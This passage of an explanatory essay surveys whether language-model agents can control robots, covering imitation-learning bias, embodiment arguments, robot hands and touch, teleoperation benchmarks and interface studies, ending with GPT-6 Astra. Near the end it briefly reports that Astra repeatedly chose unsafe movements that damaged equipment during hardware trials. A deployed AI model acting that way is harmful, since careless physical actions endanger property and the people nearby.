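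The paper shows three runs of twenty plays for each method. Of the three agents that counted their own choices as evidence, one played the same wrong machine 19 times and won 5, another also settled on a wrong machine, and the third found the best one. All three agents that treated their choices as interventions tried more machines early on and ended up mostly playing the best one. Six runs are too few to measure the difference between the methods, but the table shows why it arises.

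A robot could get into this position by copying demonstrations. Suppose people record themselves fetching a mug with the robot's arm. They put the mug away themselves, so in every recording the arm goes to the correct cupboard and reaches straight in. A motor policy that copies the recordings might open a cupboard more or less at random and reach in as though the mug had to be there. The recordings also never show anyone finding an empty cupboard and trying the next one.

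More recordings of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues write that the bias remains however capable the model is and however much data it has, as long as the expert knew something the agent can't observe. The commenter under Herd's post thought that larger scale would probably help, and it could do so indirectly if a larger model gets more out of a picture and so recovers what the expert knew. For example, if the camera picks up the mug through a glass door, the model could work out from the picture where the mug is. The researchers expect the bias to be negligible when observations are that informative.

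They address this in training by letting the agent make its own choices while an expert who knows the hidden fact watches. If the agent opens box 1, for example, the expert reveals which box would have been right. Training then raises the probability of the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the agent's own choice. Over many episodes, the agent learns that its past choices are not evidence of where the prize is.

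Recordings alone can't supply this. If the agent opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't contain what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because it was made on a day when the prize was in box 1. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded learning to act from such recordings, with no expert available, as an open problem.

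Reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and is rewarded when they work, removes the false evidence in another way. An agent that has no information about where the prize is will find it in box 1 about half the times it opens box 1, so the data is no longer evidence that opening a box puts a prize in it. Developers now train language models this way on many kinds of software task, which makes self-delusion less of a worry there than it was in 2021. It is more of a worry for a vision-language-action model trained mostly on demonstrations. A language model that plans for it may account for the possibility that the mug is elsewhere, while the vision-language-action model acts as if the mug couldn't be anywhere else.

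So the paper describes a precise mechanism behind JoeTheUser's doubt about the standard training loop, at least for training by imitation. It doesn't show that an agent needs a complete model. The corrected agent found the best slot machine without being told which one it was. But it did need to know that there were five machines and how the expert's choices depended on which one was best, and nobody gives the robot that kind of information in an unfamiliar kitchen.

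### Does it take a body?

Some people think language models lack the experience of the physical world that action requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best known of them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that large language models are not the future of AI, and that people think these systems are smart because they can manipulate language.

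LeCun has argued since 2022 for building agents around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation would change if the agent took a given action. The agent can then compare actions before taking any. LeCun shares JoeTheUser's doubts about language models, but the world model he proposes is deliberately incomplete. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

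Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, argued in a November 2025 essay, "From Words to Worlds", that language models know a great deal but are not grounded in the world. She wrote that the best of those that also handled images did little better than chance at judging distances, orientations and sizes. Findings like that go out of date quickly, so they are better evidence about the models of 2025 than about a permanent limit. *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports that a neuroscience team led from the University of Southern California argues that the next generation of AI needs a sense of embodiment to reason better and to be safer.

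Ma and Narayanan disagree. They distinguish embodiment, which means being present in physical space, from grounding, which means that an agent's symbols get their meaning from something outside the symbols. A file name is grounded for an agent that can open the file, write to it and see its contents change, even if the agent has no body.

They then define intelligence as a combination of four abilities and ask what each one requires:

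- Motivation requires grounding, because symbols alone don't make one state of the world better than another.
- Prediction doesn't even require that, since language models learned to predict text from text.
- Understanding causes requires interaction, so that the agent can see what its actions change. A digital environment with consistent rules will do.
- Learning from experience requires feedback on which states are good and a way to reach better ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

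None of the four abilities on the list requires a body, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't either. They acknowledge that this argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Someone who counts skill with physical things as part of intelligence would add a fifth ability and reach a different conclusion.

Ma and Narayanan make their most important point about acting in the world when they concede that physical intuition may require a body. They argue that an agent can be intelligent without it. This is a fair defence of their thesis, but it doesn't answer LeCun's concern about robots, because an agent that washes dishes needs to know how a wet mug slips, even if one that runs a business online doesn't.

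Their point about interaction is more useful here. If an agent comes to understand causes by acting and watching the results, a language model that operates a robot in a closed loop has at least the right kind of access to the physical world, whether or not the robot counts as its body. The model may still get too little practice or learn too slowly from it, but these are practical limits that more attempts could reduce.

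### How complete a model has to be

JoeTheUser's argument is weakest where it moves from a shortage of data to the need for a complete model. A robot with only partial information doesn't logically need a complete model to act well, and JoeTheUser's own example shows why.

The driver who sees the ball doesn't have to predict whether a child will follow. Say there is a probability p that one will, that slowing down costs c in lost time, and that hitting a child would be a harm of H. If slowing down prevents the collision, the driver should slow whenever

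p × H > c, or p > c / H

Suppose the collision would be 100,000 times as bad as the delay. The driver should slow down if the chance of a child is more than 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is 1 in 50, a driver who underestimates it a thousandfold, at 1 in 50,000, will still slow down. The best action is the same across a wide range of beliefs, so most of the missing detail wouldn't have changed it.

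A safe zone is useful because it makes the details matter less. The driver doesn't need a theory of how children behave, either, because a learned reaction such as braking when something unexpected enters the road will cover balls, dogs and loose mattresses. Pengi and Brooks's robots had such reactions built in by hand, and a network can learn them from examples.

Cautious defaults are inadequate when they keep an agent from getting much done. A robot that stops whenever it is unsure will be safe in most kitchens but will fetch very little. They also fail when the safe action depends on the situation. Stopping is usually right for a car, but not on a railway crossing. A robot arm on a table can freeze, but a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has to keep its balance and find somewhere to put the pan. The agent then has to recognise that its usual default is the dangerous choice, perhaps in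 a situation unlike any of its examples.

A weaker claim survives, about how well current agents perform and not about what agents could ever do. In situations their training didn't cover, language-model agents often fail to notice which detail should change what they do, or to find a tolerable action in time, even when their sensors show the detail and their actuators could carry out a good response.

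The cleanest way to test this claim would be to compare the agent with a person teleoperating the same robot, which means controlling it from a distance through its own sensors and actuators. Both would work in an unfamiliar kitchen with the same delay, and someone who built neither the robot nor the agent would arrange the surprises. If the person can handle them and the agent can't, the sensors and actuators were good enough for the task, and the problem is how the agent used them. If both fail, the hardware or the delay is the more likely cause.

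It would be strong evidence against the claim if an agent handled many kinds of surprises about as well as the operator without practising them first, or if the gap between them narrowed steadily as general models improved, with no new training on the robot. A high average success rate on familiar jobs would be much weaker evidence, since most attempts at a familiar job don't call for ad-hoc action. Closing the gap by adding each surprise to the training data after the robot had failed on it would not refute the claim.

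## The case that touch, hands and other hardware still fall short

Herd and JoeTheUser did not ask whether the available sensors and actuators were good enough, but Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots described in the previous section, thinks robot hands are not good enough. In September 2025 he published *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay about companies that planned to train human-shaped robots on video of people working with their hands. Figure and Tesla had both just announced such plans.

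Training networks on huge datasets had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, so the companies had reason to expect the same for hands. Brooks replies that in each of those cases engineers started from a signal that already contained the information that mattered. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a distant listener needs. Image networks copy structures that biologists found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Writing already carried language between people who never met. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a fingertip feels, send it somewhere else and play it back. A video of someone lifting a mug shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

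Brooks also doubts that the companies are training the right kind of system. A motor policy usually just reacts to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan with stages and use touch to adjust each one. He expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

He has an interest in the outcome, since his own company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers. The bigger weakness in his argument is that he generalises from three cases. One of his readers pointed out that sceptics used to say language models could never master language without access to the things words refer to, but conceded that no internet-sized store of data on dexterity exists.

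### What touch supplies

Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 light-touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slide, and others detect the skin stretching. Muscles and tendons add information about how far each finger has moved and how hard it is pulling.

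Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, but she does light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with normal fingertips, so the films are better evidence that touch makes people quick and sure than that the task is impossible without it.

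Touch matters so much for grip because of friction. A held object starts to slide when the sideways force on a fingertip exceeds the grip force times the friction coefficient, μ. If two fingers hold a mug of weight W from opposite sides, each carries half the weight, so each must press with a force of at least

F = W / (2μ)

A mug that weighs 3.5 newtons (about 350 grams) needs 3.5 newtons of force from each finger if the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, and 8.75 newtons if the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.2. A camera does not directly measure weight, grip force or friction. Squeezing hard every time would work for a mug but could damage a paper cup or a ripe peach. A fingertip that measures both pressure and sideways force can detect the first small movements at the edge of the contact, so the controller can tighten the grip before the object slips.

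Some robots can now feel an object slipping and keep hold of it. The British research agency ARIA interviewed two developers of robot touch in *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026). One of them, Zaki Hussein of Touchlab, describes an experiment in which a robot kept hold of melting ice, using an artificial skin and a model that recognised slipping. The robot didn't seem to need extremely fast readings. Making a practical sensor is harder. A stiff sensor distorts the force it measures, while a soft one has to survive wear and still give consistent readings. Hussein also says that robots lack models that can interpret touch across many objects and tasks. That is a software problem, even if the shortage of good sensors helped to cause it.

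### What robot hands can do now

For sixty years the standard robot hand has been a pair of parallel jaws. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Several makers now claim to have done so or to be close.

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes the hands of NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and explains why most robot hands measure so little about contact. Their motors usually drive the fingers through gears with ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, and friction in the gears absorbs the force of a contact before it reaches the motor. 1X instead uses tendons with ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger turns the motor and the controller can measure the push. Each hand has 22 driven joints in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. The skin measures pressure, its location, and sideways force.

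Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* has 16 driven joints, 288 touch channels across the fingers and palm, and a separate force sensor in each fingertip. It can thread a needle. A hand from the Chinese company DexRobot has 18 driven joints and room for more than 400 touch units, according to *DexRobot Showcases Humanoid Dexterous Hand With 22 Degrees of Freedom*. The human hand has about 27 independent movements, according to Wikipedia's *Humanoid hand*. Robot hands are much closer to human hands in number of joints than in touch, though counting sensors is a crude comparison because nobody knows how many a given task needs.

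The durability of the hands is less settled. Tendons have a reputation for stretching, fraying and snapping, and humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* (2026) calls hands the most failure-prone and most expensive part of a humanoid. In Xiaomi's first trials, according to BestHub, tendon cords, springs and sleeves failed before 10,000 repetitions, and a redesign raised the hand's life to 150,000. The repair site iFixit lists NEO's tendons at 2 million cycles under normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. A hand that closes ten times a minute for eight hours makes 4,800 cycles a day.

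| Part | Cycles | Working days at 4,800 cycles a day |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's early components | Under 10,000 | About 2 at most |
| NEO's tendons at peak load | 100,000 | 21 |
| Xiaomi's later hand | 150,000 | 31 |
| Honda's hand | 450,000 or more | 94 or more |
| NEO's tendons at normal load | 2,000,000 | 417 |

Each maker defines a cycle differently, so the table isn't a ranking of the hands. It does suggest that lifetimes now run from weeks to about a year of steady work. Replacing a hand every month would make many jobs uneconomical, but it wouldn't stop an agent from doing them.

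Price and supply are also problems. humanoid.guide's *XHAND 1 PRO* lists a five-fingered hand with 12 driven joints at $16,750. When 1X announced its new hands in July 2026, it had made hundreds and could make 10,000 that year, enough for 5,000 robots. A rival, AGILINK, claimed to have shipped more than 8,000 hands. Tesla had not yet shown the hand it promised for the third version of its humanoid.

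1X says its hands remove the hardware limit and leave data as the only barrier. This is a manufacturer's opinion of its own product, and NEO's tendons and skin are still unproven in ordinary kitchens with grease, crumbs and children.

### Power, lifting and falling over

A battery limits how long a robot can work more than what it can do. According to iFixit's figures, NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts four hours, which implies an average draw of about 210 watts. Six minutes of fast charging provides an hour of running, so in principle the robot could work about ten hours out of every eleven. Each arm can carry roughly 8 kilograms, which is enough for mugs, pans and most shopping bags, but not for lifting a person out of bed.

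Falling is a more serious problem for robots that walk among people. Brooks advises keeping at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid. Many people have felt safe standing next to a half-sized one, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and its motors must supply at least eight times the energy to keep it upright. It also has twice as far to fall, so a fall releases about sixteen times the energy.

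Designers can reduce the danger by using wheels, as Brooks expects them to, or by making the body lighter. NEO, for example, is 167 centimetres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, according to Heymanoid's *UNIT · NEO*. Brooks's warning therefore counts more against one popular body shape than against agents acting in the physical world.

### Tasks that were supposed to need better hands

In his essay, Brooks endorsed 15 everyday challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson had devised for humanoids, such as spreading peanut butter and using a key. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that when Holson created the challenges, he thought home robots were 15 years away.

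Three months after Brooks's essay, the robotics company Physical Intelligence attempted the challenges by training its general vision-language-action model further on each one. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots that used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, so they were far from dependable. An ordinary vision-language model given the same further training, but without the earlier training on robots, never succeeded.

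Holson had picked several tasks because he thought they needed force feedback or many-fingered hands. In a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, because the company managed with "pure vision and pincer grippers". This is the best evidence against a strong reading of Brooks. It doesn't refute Brooks's narrower claim about passive video, because the robots learned from data collected for each task on top of extensive training on robots.

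The gripper could not physically complete the two hardest challenges that Physical Intelligence left unsolved. It couldn't peel an orange without a tool. It was also too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve that had to be turned the right way out, a problem that no improvement in the model would have fixed.

### Letting a person drive the robot

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people and models control the same robots, which is close to the test proposed in the previous section. They used 18 tasks and three kinds of two-armed robot. The people moved a matching pair of arms by hand, and the robot's arms copied them. The models learned from 100 demonstrations of each task and received joint readings and pictures from three cameras, but had no touch sensors.

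The operators succeeded 100% of the time on all 18 tasks, so the arms and grippers could do these jobs. The best of the ten models, π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time. None of the models hung up the mugs or plugged in the charger in ten attempts at each task.

These failures don't support JoeTheUser's view much, either. The models had been given demonstrations of the tasks they failed, so they mostly lacked practised skill rather than the ability to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. They were also motor policies, not language-model agents. An agent that plans well would still fail if it relied on one of these policies to hang up a mug.

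A second comparison separates the slowdown caused by the robot from the slowdown caused by the model. In *Introducing PhAIL*, people and models moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People using their bare hands moved 1,331 items an hour. People driving a robot arm with a two-finger gripper moved 330, and the best model, on the same arm, moved 64. So people were about four times slower with the robot than with their hands, and the best model was about five times slower than people using the same robot. In *PhAIL*, a later paper on this benchmark, Arkhangelskiy (2026) counted lost and unfinished items against the models and found that the best one was about seven times slower than people driving the arm. He used standard training recipes, so a more carefully tuned model would probably have done better.

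The fourfold slowdown is a hardware limit, though part of it comes from the controls the person has to use. Whether it matters depends on the job. Epoch AI points out that a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for being slow.

Other teleoperated machines fit the same pattern. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford built ALOHA, a two-armed rig costing less than $20,000, and showed that an operator could thread a zip tie with its simple grippers. Surgeons have performed millions of operations with the da Vinci robot. Most versions give them little or no sensation of force, so they judge the tension in a thread by watching the tissue. NEO has an "Expert Mode" in which a remote operator takes over through a virtual-reality headset when the robot can't do a task on its own. That arrangement makes sense only if the company thinks the body can often do things the model can't.

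These cases suggest that an AI as capable as a person could use existing robots without waiting for better ones, since people can get a lot done through cheap teleoperated robots after a little practice. The argument seems sound for any task that operators can do. But it assumes that the AI can learn to use a new body as a person does, and the other two views dispute whether language-model agents can. Learning may also take more than a little practice. The operators in Chen and colleagues' real-robot tests each had more than 1,500 hours of experience and had helped collect the training data.

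### What an operator's success leaves open

Operators may have better information than the model. Someone controlling the robot through a matching pair of arms often sits beside it and watches it directly, with two eyes and a head that moves, while the model has to use the cameras. A strict test would put the operator in another room with only the camera feeds.

Operators also draw on a lifetime of touching things. Someone who has squeezed many sponges can tell roughly how hard a gripper is pressing by watching the sponge bulge. So even when a person can do a task through a robot without touch, a machine might need touch to learn the task, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. This version of Brooks's argument best fits the teleoperation results. Physical Intelligence's robots weaken it a little, since they learned several such tasks from cameras and their own movements, but they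 succeeded only about half the time.

When an operator fails, the cause is harder to identify. Chen and colleagues also had three experts use virtual reality to do 42 tasks in simulation. The experts succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best model. Their success rate was lowest, at 64%, on precise work such as inserting tubes into narrow holes. A simulated arm doesn't wear out, so some of those failures probably came from awkward controls or the time limit. A machine that commands the joints directly might do better. The evidence for a hardware limit is much stronger when the physical cause is known, as with the gripper that didn't fit into the sleeve.

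| Task | Evidence | Was the hardware enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging mugs, plugging in a charger | Operators always succeeded and ten models never did | Yes |
| Using a key, washing a greasy pan | Models did it with cameras and simple grippers, though not consistently | Yes |
| Moving items between bins | Operators were about four times slower than bare hands | Yes, but not at human speed |
| Turning a shirt sleeve the right way out, peeling an orange without a tool | The gripper was physically unsuitable | No, for that gripper |
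| Finding a key in a pocket | No camera can see it, so the fingers have to find it | Not without touch sensors |
| Unscrewing many kinds of medicine bottle | Robots may manage it in arranged demonstrations, but reliability is much harder | Unclear |

Better grippers should remove some of these limits fairly soon, and Physical Intelligence says it should fix the sleeve problem in its next hardware revision. The key in the pocket is a better example of Brooks's point. When a reader told him about a woman with a job who was born without a sense of touch, he answered that nobody without touch could pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into. Hands that might do this are now in production, but there is very little data to train them.

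## How much depends on the way a model is connected to a robot

A robot may fail to fetch a mug because the model is poor, because the hardware is poor, or because a capable model had only unsuitable commands to give. Berman and colleagues studied how much the commands matter by giving the same language models different control interfaces. They tested twelve models from five companies and published the results in July 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

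The easiest machines to control were simulated toys, including a pendulum to balance and a pair of pinball flippers. The harder ones were a simulated arm with seven joints, a Unitree Go2 robot dog with 12 joints and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. The team also ran informal trials on a real Go2. Depending on the test, the model chose every movement itself, wrote a Python program to control the robot, trained a new motor policy, or steered an existing one.

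For the toys and the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulated physics between replies, so those results show what the models could do if they replied instantly.

### Choosing every movement

The arm's tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. The model chose how the gripper should move and turn. After each movement it received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of an object. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts.

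The newer models got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. The robot dog was easier, and its results show how much the interface can matter. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs that balanced the dog about as well as the best Claude models' programs did, but they fell far behind when they had to set the motor torques themselves. A likely reason is that a model writing a program has to state the rule for balancing only once, while a model controlling the motors directly has to apply the rule correctly in hundreds of separate replies. Latency can't explain the gap, because the physics was paused while the models replied.

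The interface can also change which model looks best, so a test that uses only one interface can give a misleading ranking. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly on most of the toy tasks but was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for the pinball flippers.

### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues then paired the models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) already trained on the LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than when it moved the arm alone, but worse than MolmoAct did on its own.

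A little arithmetic shows how a fairly good supervisor can make a good policy worse. Let s be the policy's success rate on its own. Let h be the chance that the supervisor ruins an attempt that would have succeeded, and c the chance that it rescues one that would have failed. The supervised success rate is

s(1 − h) + (1 − s)c

Supervision helps only if (1 − s)c is greater than s × h, where s is the policy's success rate without supervision, c is the share of failing attempts the supervisor rescues, and h is the share of successful attempts it ruins. If a supervisor rescues a fifth of the failures and ruins a fifth of the successes, it lowers a 90% success rate to 74%, because there are nine times as many successes to ruin as failures to rescue. The same supervisor would raise a 7% success rate to 24%.

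Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although it was the best of the three at moving the arm by itself. It overrode MolmoAct too often, including when the proposed movement would have worked.

The researchers also created three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Here s is zero, so a supervisor can't lower the success rate, and any success is a gain. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 achieved some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer than before. They could often recognise that the policy was failing, even when they couldn't find a movement that worked. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the exact differences between models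 are uncertain.

### A cursor and a compass

Some of the largest gains came from giving the model a little extra information. For the arm, Berman and colleagues tried giving the model a cursor, a red X it could move around the image from the gripper's camera. The harness then reported which object was under the X and how far away it was. On ten of the LIBERO tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

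Depth maps, which use colours to show the distance to everything in the picture, hardly helped, even though they contained much the same distances as the cursor gave. This seems to be because the cursor gave the model a single number for the point it chose, while with the map the model had to work out the distance from the colours. On a real robot, the cursor would need a depth camera and software that recognises objects. Both exist, but they make mistakes that a simulator doesn't.

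The robot dog had a similar problem with directions. In these tests a trained walking policy moved the legs, and the language model only chose how fast to walk and turn. There were eleven tasks:

- Two were searches, for a table marked with a blue X and for a red sphere behind obstacles.
- Three involved barriers: a maze, a series of walls with gaps of different widths, and invisible walls between the robot and its goal.
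- Three depended on memory. The model had to visit coloured circles in a given order, find its way back after the markers along a route had vanished, or explore an arena and answer questions about its layout.
- Two tested whether the model noticed that the robot wasn't doing what it had commanded, because a turn had stopped short or because something was quietly distorting the commands.
- The last took away the camera and asked for a complete list of commands from a map.

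Mythos Preview scored at most 54 out of 100 over the whole set, and Opus 4.6 about 40. The best aid was a compass, a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, which improved the score in every configuration the team tried. A compass helps because it stops errors in heading from accumulating. Without one, a robot that misjudges its heading by ten degrees and walks ten metres ends up about 1.7 metres to one side, and the next misjudged turn adds to the error.

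Models were bad at replanning around the invisible walls. Opus 4.6 scored 15% on that task, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 3%. To do well, a model has to infer that something is in the way when the robot fails to advance, even though the camera shows an open path. That is close to the ad-hoc action JoeTheUser had in mind, and to adding the dishwasher to the list of places where a mug might be. But a camera that followed the robot from behind helped on this task, which suggests that the models were also losing track of where the robot was.

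When models had to write a list of commands from a map, they learned a simple L-shaped course with practice, and Mythos Preview needed only one example. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned a particular sequence without getting better at planning routes.

The researchers had models steer the real robot dog one loop around the office corridors. Every model failed, whatever harness or aids it had. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others reported that they were well into a new corridor when they hadn't entered it, then turned again and went the wrong way. In another trial, Grok 4.1 Fast headed for its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. Opus 4.6, which had a crosshair drawn on its camera picture, judged that a small bin to the left of the crosshair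 was out of the way, but the dog caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

In each of these cases, the camera had recorded enough for a person to do better. More reasoning time didn't reliably help, and for most models it made little difference. In the arm tests, the researchers deleted most of the record of earlier turns, keeping only the first ten and the latest few, and only Opus 4.6 got significantly worse. If the same is true of navigation, the models were steering mainly by their last few views and not building up a picture of the office.

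### Letting the model write the program

A language model that writes code can control a robot at a level that suits the model, as long as the code has functions to call. CaP-X, a framework released in 2026, tests how much this depends on functions people have already written. If the model can call a ready-made function that picks up a named object, most of the program may be a single line. Without one, the model has to locate the object, choose a grasp and work out how the arm can reach it.

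The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* gives this result in its headline, but also reports that a better harness makes up much of the difference. The framework's own agent, CaP-Agent0, had only low-level building blocks and still matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks. It also did about as well as the VLA π0.5 on part of a version of LIBERO with moved objects and reworded instructions. A model that fails with low-level functions may therefore be able to do the job with a better harness, and some of the credit for a model's success with ready-made functions belongs to the people who wrote them.

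In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) went further and used a software agent that nobody had adapted to robots. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the standard Claude agent kit for programmers and called the setup FAEA. The agent read the simulator's documentation, wrote a script to move the arm, ran it, and revised it based on the result, much as it would fix a bug.

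FAEA solved 84.9% of 120 LIBERO tasks. Its success rates on two other simulated benchmarks, ManiSkill3 and MetaWorld, were 85.7% and 96%. The same model had succeeded less than 5.5% of the time on LIBERO when Berman and colleagues had it move the arm directly.

FAEA had two large advantages besides writing code. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so it didn't need vision. It could also reset the scene and try again, and it averaged between 2 and 26 attempts depending on the task. In a real kitchen, a person would have to reset the scene and clean up anything that broke. With a limit of ten attempts, FAEA's success rate was 70.6%, so attempts beyond the tenth explain only a modest part of the gap between 5.5% and 84.9%. The rest must come from the exact positions, the code and the first few retries, and the two experiments don't show how much each contributed.

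Even when given exact positions, FAEA never managed to insert a peg in a hole and was unreliable at plugging in a charger, so better cameras wouldn't have helped with those tasks. The human tips that Tsui and colleagues added to the prompt raised the score on LIBERO to 88.2% but lowered it on ManiSkill3, where the tasks were different.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, changed these results a good deal. Earlier general-purpose models mostly had to leave movement to a specialised policy. Astra can often choose exact gripper positions itself, although it stops for seconds at a time between movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

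Robocurve, a startup that measures how well AI models control real robots, ran one of the first tests. According to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, the startup had already found that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of arms, sometimes better than MolmoAct2, a leading open vision-language-action model (VLA). In the startup's next test, Astra picked up and placed blocks. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.1 on basic handling and cost $0.94 a run, compared with $2.12 for Claude. Both models failed at tasks that needed fine precision.

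Robocurve's set of tasks was small. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 2,100 times on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, where human experts had succeeded 76% of the time. Astra chose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software with no learned policy calculated the joint angles. Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 used the same interface and succeeded 0.9% of the time.

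That is a 25-fold difference between two models from the same company using the same interface, so performance also depends on the model. The interface probably matters most when a model can almost do a task, because a very weak model fails with any interface and a very strong model could cope with an awkward interface.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, which kept Astra fixed and varied the connection. These are its results on RoboDojo, which aren't directly comparable with the 22.5% above because the two teams used different harnesses.

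| How the robot was controlled | Success rate | Tokens used by Astra (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra gave π0.5 subgoals but didn't check its movements | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra set joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Astra set target positions for the gripper | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra gave a direction and a distance | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| Astra set one to four gripper positions at a time, as it chose | 20.0% | 1.1 |
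| Astra reviewed π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra studied demonstrations, then set gripper positions | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra studied demonstrations and reviewed π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Changing only the form of the command, from joint angles to directions and distances, nearly doubled the success rate. More surprisingly, in the second row, a strong planner above a weak motor policy did no better than the policy alone, because nothing corrected the policy's movements. Once Astra could edit or reject those movements, the pair did better than either could separately. This fits the arithmetic for supervisors. MolmoAct was good at the familiar LIBERO tasks, so a supervisor could turn many successes into failures, whereas π0.5 failed more than nine times out of ten and had few successes to lose.

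A higher-level interface isn't always better, though. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra worked from camera pictures and chose the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking the right object, compared with 30% for a classical control program. When it worked from text descriptions and could only select from a list of preset movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. A preset movement helps if it fits the situation, but it also limits the model's ability to adjust.

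### More time, and real robots

Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it had demonstrations to study and ten times the usual number of steps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* attributes most of the gain from the extra steps to recovery, because Astra often noticed that a grasp had failed and tried another way. Seth Herd expected this kind of error-checking to make up for unreliable parts, and here it roughly tripled the success rate.

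Episodes with the larger allowance lasted more than three hours on average. Even on a set of LIBERO tasks that Astra nearly always completed, each episode took almost an hour and about a million tokens, which the researchers price at roughly a dollar. Checking also sometimes failed. When Astra had to hang up mugs, it saw a handle overlap a peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another task, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, which Astra could not undo with extra steps.

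The same researchers ran Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a wheeled robot, it completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials. Astra also directed a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the kind of robot that no earlier model had been able to stand up in simulation. Here the manufacturer's controller handled walking and balance, while Astra controlled where the robot walked and how it moved its arms. It succeeded in five of six attempts at two simple tasks.

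The result of one trial depended on where the cameras were. Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the flower blocked the wrist camera's view of the vase's mouth. Astra failed with one arm but succeeded with two, by moving the free arm until its camera faced the vase. A person teleoperating the robot would usually look at the vase directly, so recorded demonstrations contain few examples of moving an arm to get a better view.

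Trying again is also riskier with a real robot. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials because Astra repeatedly chose unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

Navigation has improved since the failed office loops, at least in simulation. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra followed 92% of a set of written route instructions and found the right object in 82% of household searches, though often after long detours. Nobody seems to have repeated the office loop with Astra.

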